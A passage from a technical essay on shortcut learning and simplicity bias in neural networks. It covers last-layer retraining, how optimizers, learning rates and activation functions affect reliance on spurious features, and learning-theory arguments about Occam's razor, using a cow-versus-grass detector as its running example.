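It is less clear how much simplicity bias contributed. Many people with Covid have normal-looking X-rays, so in the training data the source of the image predicted the label more accurately than the lungs did. Even a learner with no preference for simple features could have used it. In this respect the case resembles the ink marks around skin lesions more than the cow problem. Text markers may also have been easy to learn, since they are small, high-contrast and similar from one image to the next, but the audit did not separate the effect of that ease from the effect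 of their accuracy.

Later work looked for shortcuts in the data themselves. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers each designed to detect one shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast. These classifiers could tell positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that more images of the same kind would not necessarily have solved the problem.

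Medical researchers were still working on such shortcuts in 2026. *RoentMod* lists hospital-specific markers, patients' age and sex, and devices such as pacemakers among the known causes of shortcuts in chest X-rays. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* addresses videos of gallbladder surgery, where the equipment in view can bias a model.

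### Is the core feature missing, or only outweighed?

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the object. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers, so a useful feature could be present but have too little weight. Too little weight would be much easier to fix than a feature the network never learned.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They varied how often the background matched the bird in the training data and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network did worst. They also tested the same networks on birds against a plain grey background.

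| Training backgrounds that matched the bird | Worst-group accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network in the bottom row usually failed on the hardest combination, but it recognised birds almost as well as the others in images without a background. That ability may not have come from this dataset, though, because the researchers started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet.

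They therefore ran another test with a network that had no pre-training, using two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues. A handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half served as the shortcut, and a harder image in the bottom half determined the label. When the digit always matched the label in training, the network had 0% accuracy on images where the halves disagreed. The researchers then kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a balanced set, in which the digit did not predict the label. This gave high accuracy when the bottom half showed other digits or clothing.

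A new last layer did not work as well for the original cars and trucks. But if the shortcut failed in even 1% of the training images, a new last layer did nearly as well on cars and trucks as a network trained without the shortcut. In these experiments, the core feature was hard to recover only when the shortcut never failed in training and was far simpler than the core feature.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found further evidence that the last layer often causes poor accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the groups with the highest loss, can do much better than ordinary training on the worst group, but the improvement came largely from better weights in the last layer. Ordinary training had learned core features of similar quality.

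In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit of retraining the last layer depended on the balance of groups in the new data. When the balance was the same as in the original training set, retraining gave no improvement over ordinary training. They had started from a version of the hypothesis that retraining works because gradient descent, applied to new examples, finds a classifier with a large margin, but they found evidence against it. The last layer approached the maximum-margin solution extremely slowly, and the size of the margin was a poor guide to accuracy on each group.

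The developer therefore has to supply much of the missing information herself. To repair a cow detector that relies on grass, she needs photographs of cows without grass, or at least a way to give more weight to the few she has. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found that retraining the last layer on the original data helped when they added a heavy penalty on large weights. But if the data contain no exceptions, nothing in them identifies grass as the feature to discard.

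### How a learned shortcut slows the core feature

Qiu and colleagues also studied how the shortcut's simplicity and reliability affect learning of the core feature. In one of their tasks, the core feature was the parity of 10 bits and the shortcut was the parity of 4 others. At the start of training, the gradient towards an s-bit shortcut exceeds the gradient towards a c-bit core feature by a factor that grows like n^((c − s)/2), where n is the number of inputs, which is n³ in this task.

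Once the network has learned the shortcut, the core feature gets a weaker gradient than it would have had on its own. With logistic loss, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. Suppose the network trusts the shortcut exactly as much as its reliability warrants. It then gives the wrong label a probability of λ when the shortcut is right, and 1 − λ when it is wrong. The average pull is

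(1 − λ)·λ + λ·(1 − λ) = 2λ(1 − λ)

Without a shortcut, the network would initially give each label a probability of 1/2, so the pull would be 1/2. The shortcut therefore multiplies the gradient for the core feature by 4λ(1 − λ). This factor is 0.36 if the shortcut is right 90% of the time, 0.04 at 99% and 0.004 at 99.9%.

The experiments showed a similar pattern. Making the shortcut more reliable had little effect up to a threshold, beyond which the network took far longer to learn the core feature. Simpler shortcuts generally caused longer delays, but even one almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning. With unlimited fresh examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. With limited data, slower learning led to worse performance.

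The shortcut and the core feature mostly ended up in separate groups of hidden units, and when the shortcut was reliable, its units kept their weights long after the network had learned the core feature. This would explain why retraining the last layer works, since it can reduce the weights on one group of units without damaging the other. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same separation in their simulations.

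However, the network may not have learned any core features to recover. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a two-layer convolutional network that fails to learn the core features through ordinary training, even on fairly simple data. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training reliably learns useful core features only if they have less noise than the spurious ones. In its model, the label varies randomly around what the core features predict, and the spurious features vary randomly around what the label predicts.

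The Covid classifiers seem to have been on the unfavorable side of that condition, because the lungs predicted the label imperfectly while the image's source predicted it perfectly. If the condition carries over to X-rays, a developer could not count on training a new last layer to recover the signs of disease.

### Core features can lose even when they are simple

A spurious feature can be more complex than the core feature, and simplicity bias can then protect the network from relying on it. In Marty and colleagues' experiment, it did so with watermarks until there was enough data to learn them. Simplicity bias has more trouble explaining cases where the network relies on the spurious feature even though the core feature is both simple and more accurate.

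Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for such cases in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. In their simplest example, a linear classifier has two inputs. If the task is to recognize cows, these could be shape, which always equals the label, +1 or −1, and grass, which is also +1 or −1 but matches the label only, say, 90% of the time. The maximum-margin classifier ignores grass. Gradient descent eventually approaches that classifier, but it starts by moving each weight in proportion to how well its feature agrees with the label on average, which is 1 for shape and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for grass.

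With the exponential loss e^(−y w·x), a close relative of logistic loss, the grass weight settles near ½ ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.1. The shape weight keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of training time (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), so the grass weight is still about 17% of the shape weight at time 1,000 and 8% at time 1,000,000. This classifier correctly classifies an ordinary cow on a beach, but at time 1,000 it would fail on a scene whose background reading was six times as strong as in training.

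The scale of the background matters during training too. If the grass reading is ±1.2 instead of ±1, the classifier gets the cow on the beach wrong after its first step, because the background's contribution is 0.8 × 1.2² = 1.15 times that of shape. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a similar condition for wide networks. Early in training, exceptions end up on the wrong side on average if

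βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c

where βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the share of examples in the majority. They also trained a standard image network on Waterbirds, and its response to the background developed much faster than its response to the bird.

Networks trained on real datasets also rely on grass for another reason, which would persist even if training ran forever. As a training set grows, it includes harder examples, so a classifier needs larger weights to fit them all with the same margin. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed this for handwritten digits and small photographs. Fitting every photograph using shape alone usually requires a much larger weight norm than fitting only the exceptions, such as cows without grass, because there are few exceptions. A classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using grass for most photographs and just enough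 shape to fit the exceptions.

Their theorem puts bounds on the weight that the maximum-margin classifier gives to grass:

1 − 2√(V/W) ≤ grass weight ≤ W/V − 1

If W is 25 times V, the grass weight is at least 0.6. The photographs closest to the boundary have an output of 1 on the correct side. Switching grass from +1 to −1 lowers that output by at least 1.2, so the classifier gets those photographs wrong. If the exceptions are as demanding as the full dataset, V equals W and the grass weight is at most zero.

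The mixture of shape and grass has smaller weights than shape alone but probably a longer description, so whether learning the mixture counts against simplicity bias depends on how we measure simplicity. In the example with two inputs, shape alone is simpler by both measures, and the classifier relies on grass only because training stops too soon.

Another of their experiments isolates the effect of how often each kind of example appears. They gave a network two copies of every image, one with a spurious cue that matched the label and one with a cue that did not. They trained other networks on the same data, but duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change which rules fit the data or how complex those rules are, but the networks trained with them relied more on the cue. This happened with both a fully connected network on digits and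 a ResNet on small photographs.

Balancing the data doesn't remove every effect of simplicity bias, though. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, combined an easy pair of image classes with a hard pair in one task, using equal numbers of each and no spurious cue. The gap in test accuracy between the easy and hard images was larger than when they trained a separate network on each pair. So even if a developer balances the backgrounds in her photographs, the network may still neglect the cows that are hardest to recognise.

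## Do ordinary training settings change which feature wins?

Developers usually choose an optimizer or learning rate to make training fast and stable, and they often reuse settings that worked for someone else. Those settings can also change which feature the network relies on, even when the training data stay the same.

### SGD and Muon

SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the weights that reduce the loss fastest also grow fastest. Muon is a newer optimizer that became popular because it trains networks more quickly, and DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4, a large language model. Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. The gradient for that matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each with its own strength, which one can write as

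G = USVᵀ

where U and V hold the directions of the patterns and S holds their strengths. Muon drops S and updates the weights with UVᵀ, so every pattern gets a step of the same size. (In practice it uses a fast approximation, and applies it to a running average of recent gradients.)

In the two-layer cow model, gradient descent grew the weight for shape three times as fast as the weight for grass, and shape ended up supplying 99.85% of the output. A simplified Muon, without the approximation or the averaging, would grow both weights at the same speed. If both start at 0.01, they reach 0.5 together, and shape supplies only 75% of the output. The table also gives the result when the grass measurement is ten times larger.

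| Scale of the grass measurement | Shape's share, gradient descent | Shape's share, simplified Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.85% | 75% |
| Ten times larger | 0.24% | 23% |

Muon splits the output more evenly between shape and grass than gradient descent does, which hurts when shape is the stronger feature and helps when grass is. Suppose a cow on a beach is mostly hidden, so its shape reading is a quarter of the usual value. On the original scale, the gradient descent model still outputs "cow", but the Muon model outputs "no cow". On the larger scale, both models misclassify even a fully visible cow on a beach, but the gradient descent model barely responds to shape.

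Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found a similar reversal in a small convolutional network. They added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the digit. Either the digit or the pixel, which they treated as spurious, was enough to predict every training label. On test images where the pixel's position matched a different digit, the network trained with SGD relied more on the digit, while the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. The SGD network still relied more on the digit after training for ten times as long.

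The researchers also varied the brightness of the pixel and compared the best accuracy each network reached on digits without a pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was dim, and Muon did better when it was bright. The same happened when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. So a developer who doesn't know whether the spurious feature is stronger than the core one can't tell from this research which optimizer to use.

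In another test, small transformers learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The transformer trained with SGD could also count in steps of −2, which was not in its training data, but the one trained with Muon could not. SGD lost this advantage when the researchers replaced squared error with cross-entropy loss, and also when they added either layer normalisation or fully connected layers, both standard transformer components. So even with a single optimizer, the bias towards a simple shared rule can depend on details that a developer might change for other reasons.

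### SGD and Adam

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, adjusts the step for each weight separately. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. A weight whose gradients are always small therefore moves about as far as one whose gradients are always large, and on the first step only the sign of the gradient matters.

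*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared Adam with SGD on 50-bit inputs. The core feature, a complicated rule involving eight of the bits, always gave the right label. The spurious feature was a single bit that was right 90% of the time. SGD reached 89.6% accuracy on new examples, about what the single bit alone would give, while Adam reached 97.9%.

To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers retrained the last layer to output each feature in turn and measured how well its output correlated with that feature. With SGD, the correlation was higher for the spurious feature (0.78) than for the core feature (0.51). Adam reversed the order, with 0.87 for the core feature and 0.36 for the spurious one.

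These figures come from one choice of starting weights. With three other choices, SGD scored between 95% and 96%, only 1.7 to 3.1 points behind Adam. Much of the eight-point gap therefore came from combining SGD with those particular starting weights, another setting that few developers choose with features in mind.

Vasudeva and colleagues also tested four standard datasets with spurious features. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land.

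| Dataset | Task | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | Hair colour in portraits | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | 43.7% | 69.6% |

The differences on the two image datasets are smaller than the variation between runs. The differences on text are large, but on CivilComments SGD also did about 11 points worse on average across the groups, so it may have trained the network badly. MultiNLI is better evidence of a difference in bias because the averages there were less than two points apart.

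Training with Adam instead of SGD doesn't reliably prevent a network from using a shortcut. Vasudeva and colleagues repeated the experiment in which each image joins a digit to a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always indicated the correct label, and the digit did so 95% of the time. A ResNet-18's accuracy on the worst group was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. When the digit indicated the correct label 99% of the time, accuracy was below 1% with both.

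Dragutinović and colleagues, however, found that Adam could do worse than SGD when the spurious pixel was dim. The two results are compatible if Adam, like Muon, makes a network rely more evenly on strong and weak features. Vasudeva and colleagues chose tasks in which the spurious feature was easier to learn, so relying on both features more evenly should help.

### The learning rate

A developer who keeps the same optimizer still has to choose the learning rate, which sets the size of its steps. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) varied the learning rate on several image tasks. In one, each image contained two digits, and the dimmer digit on the left determined the label. The brighter digit on the right matched the label in 97.5% of the training images. In another, the label was the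 shape of a digit, and its colour was the spurious feature.

They trained nearly all of their networks until the networks classified every training image correctly, then tested them on unbiased data, where the spurious feature gave no information about the label. The table uses the paper's supplementary results to show the lowest and highest accuracy for each range of learning rates.

| Task | Network | Lowest | Highest |
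|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Two digits | ResNet-18 | 85.4% | 95.6% |
| Two digits | Fully connected | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Coloured digits | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Digit and photograph | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Digit and photograph | Fully connected | 35.2% | 35.4% |

Larger learning rates generally gave higher accuracy, until they became so large that training broke down. The effect ranged from almost nothing to 54 percentage points and was usually greater in larger networks. Barsbey and colleagues warn that any method that assumes a "default" behaviour for SGD should account for the learning rate's effect.

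Their explanation again involves the exceptions. A large learning rate makes the network's outputs grow quickly while the network still relies on the spurious feature, so it becomes confidently wrong about the exceptions. Suppose the network's output is 2 in favour of the class the spurious feature indicates, and 2.5% of the images are exceptions. With logistic loss, the exceptions then account for about 30% of the total loss. If the output triples to 6, they account for about 98%, and the next updates mostly push the network away from the spurious feature. With a small learning rate, the network can memorise the exceptions without their ever making up so much of the loss.

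In support of this, accuracy on unbiased data correlated with the peak share of the loss that came from exceptions during training. Barsbey and colleagues say that their account is far from complete. If their account is right, a larger learning rate would not help in this way in the original cow problem, which has no exceptions.

### The activation function

Each hidden unit applies an activation function to its total input. Most of the networks described so far use ReLU, which contributes to simplicity bias. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let an algorithm design the function instead. They described its shape by the heights of about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the current shape, and an outer loop adjusted the shape to improve the network's performance on validation data. Each round began with new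 random weights so that the result would not depend on one lucky start.

The search found little improvement over ReLU for classifying standard sets of small images. When it started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a widely used smooth variant. But the learned functions did clearly better than ReLU on the same images when the networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes. They also did better on 16 datasets of tabular records, where decision trees often beat ordinary networks. On modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock, networks with a learned function generalised about ten times faster. In most of these cases, the better networks computed more complex functions.

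Teney and colleagues then used images from ten classes that joined a digit to a photograph, where each half predicted the label. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, and its accuracy from the photograph alone was no better than chance. The researchers designed two new activation functions, one using validation images where only the digit was informative and the other using validation images where only the photograph was. Each function moved the network towards the feature that was informative in its validation set, even though both halves of the training images still predicted the label.

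The shift towards photographs was only partial, since accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on images where only the photograph gave the label. With enough further training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digit, so the developer's choice of when to stop also mattered.

### Training against features already learned

A more direct way to change the outcome is to stop a network from learning the same feature twice. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* describes a method that trains a network, records the three strongest input directions in each weight matrix, and then starts again from new weights, this time removing any movement along the recorded directions from every update. After each round, it adds three more directions to the list.

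The test used Shah and colleagues' original images, which pair a digit with a photograph of a car or truck. In the first rounds, the networks relied on the digit alone, as Shah and colleagues' networks had. In later rounds, replacing the photograph with one from the other class caused errors more than 60% of the time, while replacing the digit caused errors less than half the time. Repeated training with Muon didn't have this effect, so giving weak patterns larger steps was not enough to make the network use the photograph.

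On larger image networks, the method had no clear advantage. Groups of networks trained this way reached 30.4% accuracy when their features were used for a related task, compared with 29.8% for groups whose networks differed only in their random seeds. The proposed explanation is that a network can store the same feature along a different direction, which would satisfy the restriction without adding anything new.

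Even where the method works, it produces a series of networks, and the developer has to choose one. Error on ordinary validation images rose in the later rounds, so a developer who chose the network with the lowest error would pick an early one that relied on the digit.

### What can a recipe's record show?

A full set of training choices can determine the outcome for every seed, even if nobody considered which feature those choices favour. Suppose that, with every seed, SGD returned the digit rule and Muon returned the pixel rule. A developer who chose Muon because it was faster would then get the pixel rule for a reason unrelated to pixels or digits. Her success would not depend on the seed, but it would still depend on her choice of optimiser, which could easily have been different.

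One reply is that people keep training recipes because they work. Teney and colleagues write that ReLU's suitability for image classification is "not accidental", since researchers chose it by trial and error, largely on image tasks. Their own search supports this, because it allowed very different alternatives but found nothing much better. Barsbey and colleagues found that larger learning rates improved accuracy on standard image datasets as well as on the unbiased tests. A developer who tuned the learning rate for ordinary accuracy might therefore get a more reliable network without trying to.

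The strength of this reply depends on the data people used to compare the recipes. In the two-digit task, suppose the digits match by chance in a tenth of the unbiased images, and the best and worst ResNet-50s classify all of those correctly. Their accuracies on the exceptions, where the digits don't match, are then about 95% and 36%. On validation data with the same 2.5% of exceptions as the training set, they would score about 99.9% and 98.4%. The gap between them would be 1.5 points, compared with 54 on the unbiased images.

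A careful developer could still notice that. Among 1,000 validation images there would be about 25 exceptions, and the worse network would get about 16 of them wrong, compared with one for the better network. If only one image in 1,000 were an exception, however, there would be a 37% chance that 1,000 validation images contained none. If the correlation never fails in the data source, a larger validation set doesn't help.

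A developer who keeps the training recipe with the best validation score may even keep one that encourages the network to use grass. If some cows are hard to see, a network that uses grass as well as the cow may score higher on validation photographs with the same correlation between cows and grass.

Researchers often compare optimizers using information that a developer may not have. Dragutinović and colleagues judged each optimizer by its best accuracy on digits without the pixel. For the four standard datasets, Vasudeva and colleagues chose the models with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires knowing the spurious feature in each example. These comparisons are reasonable, but they don't show that ordinary validation would have led to the same choice.

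A training recipe's good record on other tasks is some evidence that it will suit a new one, provided that the new task resembles them in the relevant way. ReLU's success at classifying digits did not carry over to predicting their values as numbers, even though the images were identical. No single recipe can suit both the cow developer and the surveyor, but they use the same photographs, so validation gives them no reason to choose different recipes.

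## Is there reason to expect simple features to track the truth?

A general argument that simple rules tend to be right would give us a reason to trust them beyond a training recipe's record on similar tasks. If the argument held, a network's success with simple rules would be more than an accident of the task. But anyone making such an argument has to address a theorem that seems to rule it out.

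### When every learner ties

Suppose we describe each photograph by two yes-or-no features, whether it contains a cow shape and whether it contains grass. The training set has cows on grass, labelled "yes", and scenes with neither, labelled "no". It has no cows on beaches and no empty pastures, so it doesn't determine how to label those photographs. There are four ways to label these two kinds of photograph, and each matches a task somebody might have.

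| Task | Cow on a beach | Empty pasture | Shape rule gets right | Grass rule gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find cows | yes | no | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Find pasture | no | yes | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Find cows or pasture | yes | yes | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Find cows on pasture | no | no | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Averaged over the four tasks, both rules get half of the unseen photographs right. So does any other rule, because its output for each unseen photograph is correct in exactly two of the four tasks. A learner that always picked the most complicated rule it could find would therefore have the same average accuracy.

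Schaffer (1994) and Wolpert (1996) proved the general version, known as a no-free-lunch theorem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* that every learner's accuracy on unseen examples is 50% when averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems. The advantage of simplicity in the Boolean-function experiment therefore had to disappear when averaged over all targets.

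The average gives every possible labelling the same weight. That is like assuming that coin tosses determine the labels of the unseen examples, so the training data carry no information about them. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, calls this assumption question-begging because it makes learning impossible from the start. But another version of the theorem doesn't need that assumption. For every learner, there is some task on which it will probably do badly while a different learner does well. Every learner therefore relies on some assumption about its task, and the question is whether a preference for simplicity is a good one.

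### Real data have patterns

Goldblum and colleagues argue that there is reason to expect simple features to track the truth, because real data are far from random. They measure a string's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. At most one string in about 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string, so a random set of labels can almost never be compressed much.

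Real labels can often be compressed. The researchers trained networks to predict the labels in a range of tables and image collections. They added up the bits needed to store the compressed network, the code to run it and the information about the labels that its predictions left out. For most of the datasets, the total was far fewer bits than listing the labels would take.

They also tested whether one preference could serve unrelated problems. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the images. Such networks detect patterns among neighbouring pixels. Although those patterns meant nothing here, the networks still predicted well, and a bound based only on how far they could be compressed guaranteed most of their accuracy.

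Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, turns this into general advice to use a very flexible learner with a mild preference for simple solutions. One example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that rises with the power of each term. It fits a straight line if the data lie on one, and otherwise uses the higher powers as needed. Such a learner can still find a complicated rule, but it needs more evidence to do so.

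### What a guarantee requires

Wilson supports this advice with a bound on how often a rule makes mistakes. For a yes-or-no classifier, it takes the form

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here R(h) is the error rate of rule h on new examples from the same source as the training data, and R̂(h) is its error rate on the n training examples. K(h) is its description length in bits, in a code that somebody fixed before seeing the data. The guarantee can fail with probability δ, which the user chooses. (No complete description in the code may be the beginning of another.)

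The derivation of the bound starts with a single rule fixed in advance. The chance that its training error is lower than its true error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). But a learner that searches through many rules may find one that fits the training data by luck. To keep the total risk of being misled below δ, we divide δ among all the rules. A rule with a K-bit description gets the share 2^(−K), and these shares add up to at most 1. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to 2^(−K)δ and solving for t gives the square root in the bound, which is larger for longer descriptions because they get smaller shares.

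Such bounds can be informative even for large networks. Wilson cites one that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% confidence.

The derivation doesn't assume that short descriptions are more likely to be true. It only requires someone to assign the shares before seeing the data. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) reports that Judea Pearl noticed something similar in 1978, that the guarantee depends on how many rules the learner can choose from, not on what those rules are like. There are only 2,047 strings of at most 10 bits, so a learner restricted to rules with such short descriptions has few chances to pick one that fits the data only by luck. If we wrote down 2,047 very complicated rules in advance, a learner restricted to those would get an equally good guarantee.

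### Simple in which language?

Description length also depends on the code. Someone could take any code and change it so that the single digit 0 stands for the grass rule and every other description keeps its old form with a 1 in front. The grass rule then takes one bit, and no other rule's description grows by more than one bit. Someone else could do the same for the shape rule. Both codes give valid bounds, but the grass rule is simpler under the first and the shape rule is simpler under the second.

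In a sequel also titled *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg quotes a standard textbook: "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses." Choosing the language before seeing the training set is what matters instead.

One common response is to measure complexity in a general-purpose programming language. The shortest programs for the same rule in two such languages differ in length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. That constant hardly matters for very long programs, but it could easily be thousands of bits, more than enough to change which of two short rules counts as simpler.

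A neural network has something like its own language for describing rules. Wilson measures description length with the architecture taken as given, and Marty and colleagues measured it by how quickly a network learns a feature. These measures determine which rules are simple for a particular network, but they don't explain why the rule for recognising cows should be one of them.

### Two arguments that don't assume a simple truth

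Sterkenburg avoids the choice of language by measuring the simplicity of a whole class of rules. The VC dimension of a class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, the rules that output "cow" whenever a given measurement is above some threshold can give a single photograph either label. But no rule outputs "cow" for one photograph and "no cow" for another with a higher measurement. The VC dimension is therefore 1, however we describe the rules.

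This notion of simplicity can differ from our intuitions. Sine curves need only one adjustable number, their frequency, but the class of all sine curves has infinite VC dimension because it can fit arbitrarily large sets of labels.

The core argument rests on a theorem about learners that pick the rule with the lowest training error. If a class has a finite VC dimension d, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen rule's true error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most a constant times

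√((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

If d is infinite, no learner has a guarantee of this kind. A developer who wants a strong guarantee therefore has a reason to express what she knows about the problem as the simplest class she can. Sterkenburg stresses that the developer's knowledge also limits how simple she should make the class. A class with only one rule has a VC dimension of zero, but it leaves nothing to learn, and that one rule may be terrible.

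This advice is hard to apply to large neural networks because they are so flexible. The sequel by Sterkenburg deals with rich classes by dividing them into a sequence of smaller ones with increasing VC dimension. The learner then picks the rule with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that is larger for classes later in the sequence. With this form of regularization, the learner accepts a slightly worse fit in exchange for a simpler class.

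The argument for penalizing complexity doesn't require the best rule to be simple, because the penalty can shrink the margin in the guarantee much more than it can enlarge it. Suppose there are 100 classes, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. Without a penalty, the guarantee always depends on d = 100. With one, it depends on the VC dimension of the smallest class that contains the best rule, plus a term of ln 100, or about 4.6, for choosing among 100 classes. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 44% smaller if the best rule is already in the 25th class, and about 2% larger if it appears only in the 100th.

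She can also partly tell which case she is in. If the learner picks a rule from an early class, its training error reliably indicates its true error, whether that is low or high. If it picks a rule from a late class, her sequence probably didn't suit the problem, and she can try another. Sterkenburg therefore regards the preference for simplicity as a good method, not a claim about the world.

It is less clear that the argument covers gradient descent, because the argument concerns a learner with an explicit penalty and a sequence of classes chosen in advance. Simplicity bias can arise without either. Sterkenburg makes no claim about less well-understood techniques such as early stopping, and leaves to later work the networks that generalise well without an explicit penalty.

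### Simplicity as a stand-in for facts

The philosopher John Norton doubts that simplicity by itself can justify an inference. In his material theory of induction, facts about the subject justify an inference, and appeals to simplicity stand in for those facts. In an example Sterkenburg adapts from Norton, a sample of some salt has crystals of a certain form, and we infer that all samples of it do. The principle that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form supports this inference. Without that principle, the simplicity of "they are all alike" would be no reason to believe it.

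Norton applies the same analysis to curve fitting. Sterkenburg reports Norton's view that preferring simple curves works only when three kinds of background fact hold. There must be a suitable account of how errors enter the data, the language for describing the curves must make the true ones simple, and the curves we try first must correspond to stronger or more probable processes.

In the cow problem, the relevant fact might be that a cow on a beach has the same shape as a cow in a field but no grass around it. That is a good reason to rely on shape, and it would still be one if shape took ten times as many bits to describe.

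Sterkenburg replies that Norton's picture is too coarse, because regularization can be a sensible strategy for someone who doesn't know whether the truth is simple. That seems right when more data can expose a poor choice of sequence. But the two views differ less over equally accurate rules. Sterkenburg accepts that the theory doesn't determine which sequence to use. If the data never separate shape from grass, the choice between them depends only on their order in the sequence. The developer can't tell from her training error if that order is wrong, so she needs facts of Norton's kind to justify it.

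### Low error and the right feature

These guarantees all cover new examples from the same source as the training data, where the shape rule and the grass rule are both perfect. To see how this affects the bound, take the invented description lengths from earlier, 100 bits for the grass rule and 600 for the shape rule, with 10,000 training photographs and 95% confidence.

| | Grass rule | Shape rule |
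|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0% | 0% |
| Guaranteed maximum error, same source | 6.0% | 14.5% |
| Actual error, same source | 0% | 0% |
| Error on cows on beaches | 100% | 0% |

The grass rule has the better guarantee, but it isn't more accurate, even on photographs from the same source. With more data, the error that each guarantee allows approaches zero, so the difference between them disappears. Neither guarantee applies to photographs of cows on beaches, because the source contains none.

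The argument about classes also gives no reason to prefer one rule over the other. A class that contains only the shape rule has a VC dimension of 0, and so does one that contains only the grass rule. A class that contains both has a VC dimension of 1. A learner that minimizes training error over that class can return either rule, and the guarantee holds in both cases.

The problem remains if the source contains a few exceptions. A rule guaranteed to have at most 6% error can still be wrong about every photograph in a group that makes up less than 6% of the total.

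Sterkenburg reports that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos has criticised this version of Occam's razor: if two rules have the same training error, we should prefer the simpler one because it will probably have a lower error on new data. Domingos objects that for every domain where the simpler rule is more accurate, there is another where the more complex one is. Even if this razor were correct, it would not help with the cow problem, where the two rules also have the same error on new data from the same source.

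The philosopher Kevin Kelly also objects that people act on predictions and can change the world by doing so. Suppose a farmer uses the detector to find cows on an overgrazed pasture and moves them to the beach. The photographs then change because the detector worked. Sterkenburg accepts this as a limit on the whole theory, which covers prediction from a source that stays the same.

Evidence that real data are compressible can show that the labels follow some short rule, but it also doesn't help us choose between these two rules. The developer's "cow" labels and the surveyor's "pasture" labels are identical on the training photographs, so either rule compresses both sets equally well.

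The grass rule's being shorter is not a good reason to think it is the true one. If we gave each rule a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the odds would favour the grass rule by 2⁵⁰⁰ to 1. That would be an odd conclusion for a developer who already knows she wants to find cows. The surveyor would get the same recommendation, and it can't be right for both of them.

### What further premise would help?

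Extending a guarantee to new circumstances requires a premise about which of the equally accurate rules is right. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that, of all the models that fit the training distribution equally well, the true model is the simplest by some measure R chosen beforehand. In one version of the theory, every other such model scores worse on R by at least a fixed gap Δ.

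They then study a learner that minimises the training loss plus a multiple of R. With high probability and enough data, its extra loss in the new circumstances, compared with the true model, is at most about

(A + B/Δ²) · (log n)/n

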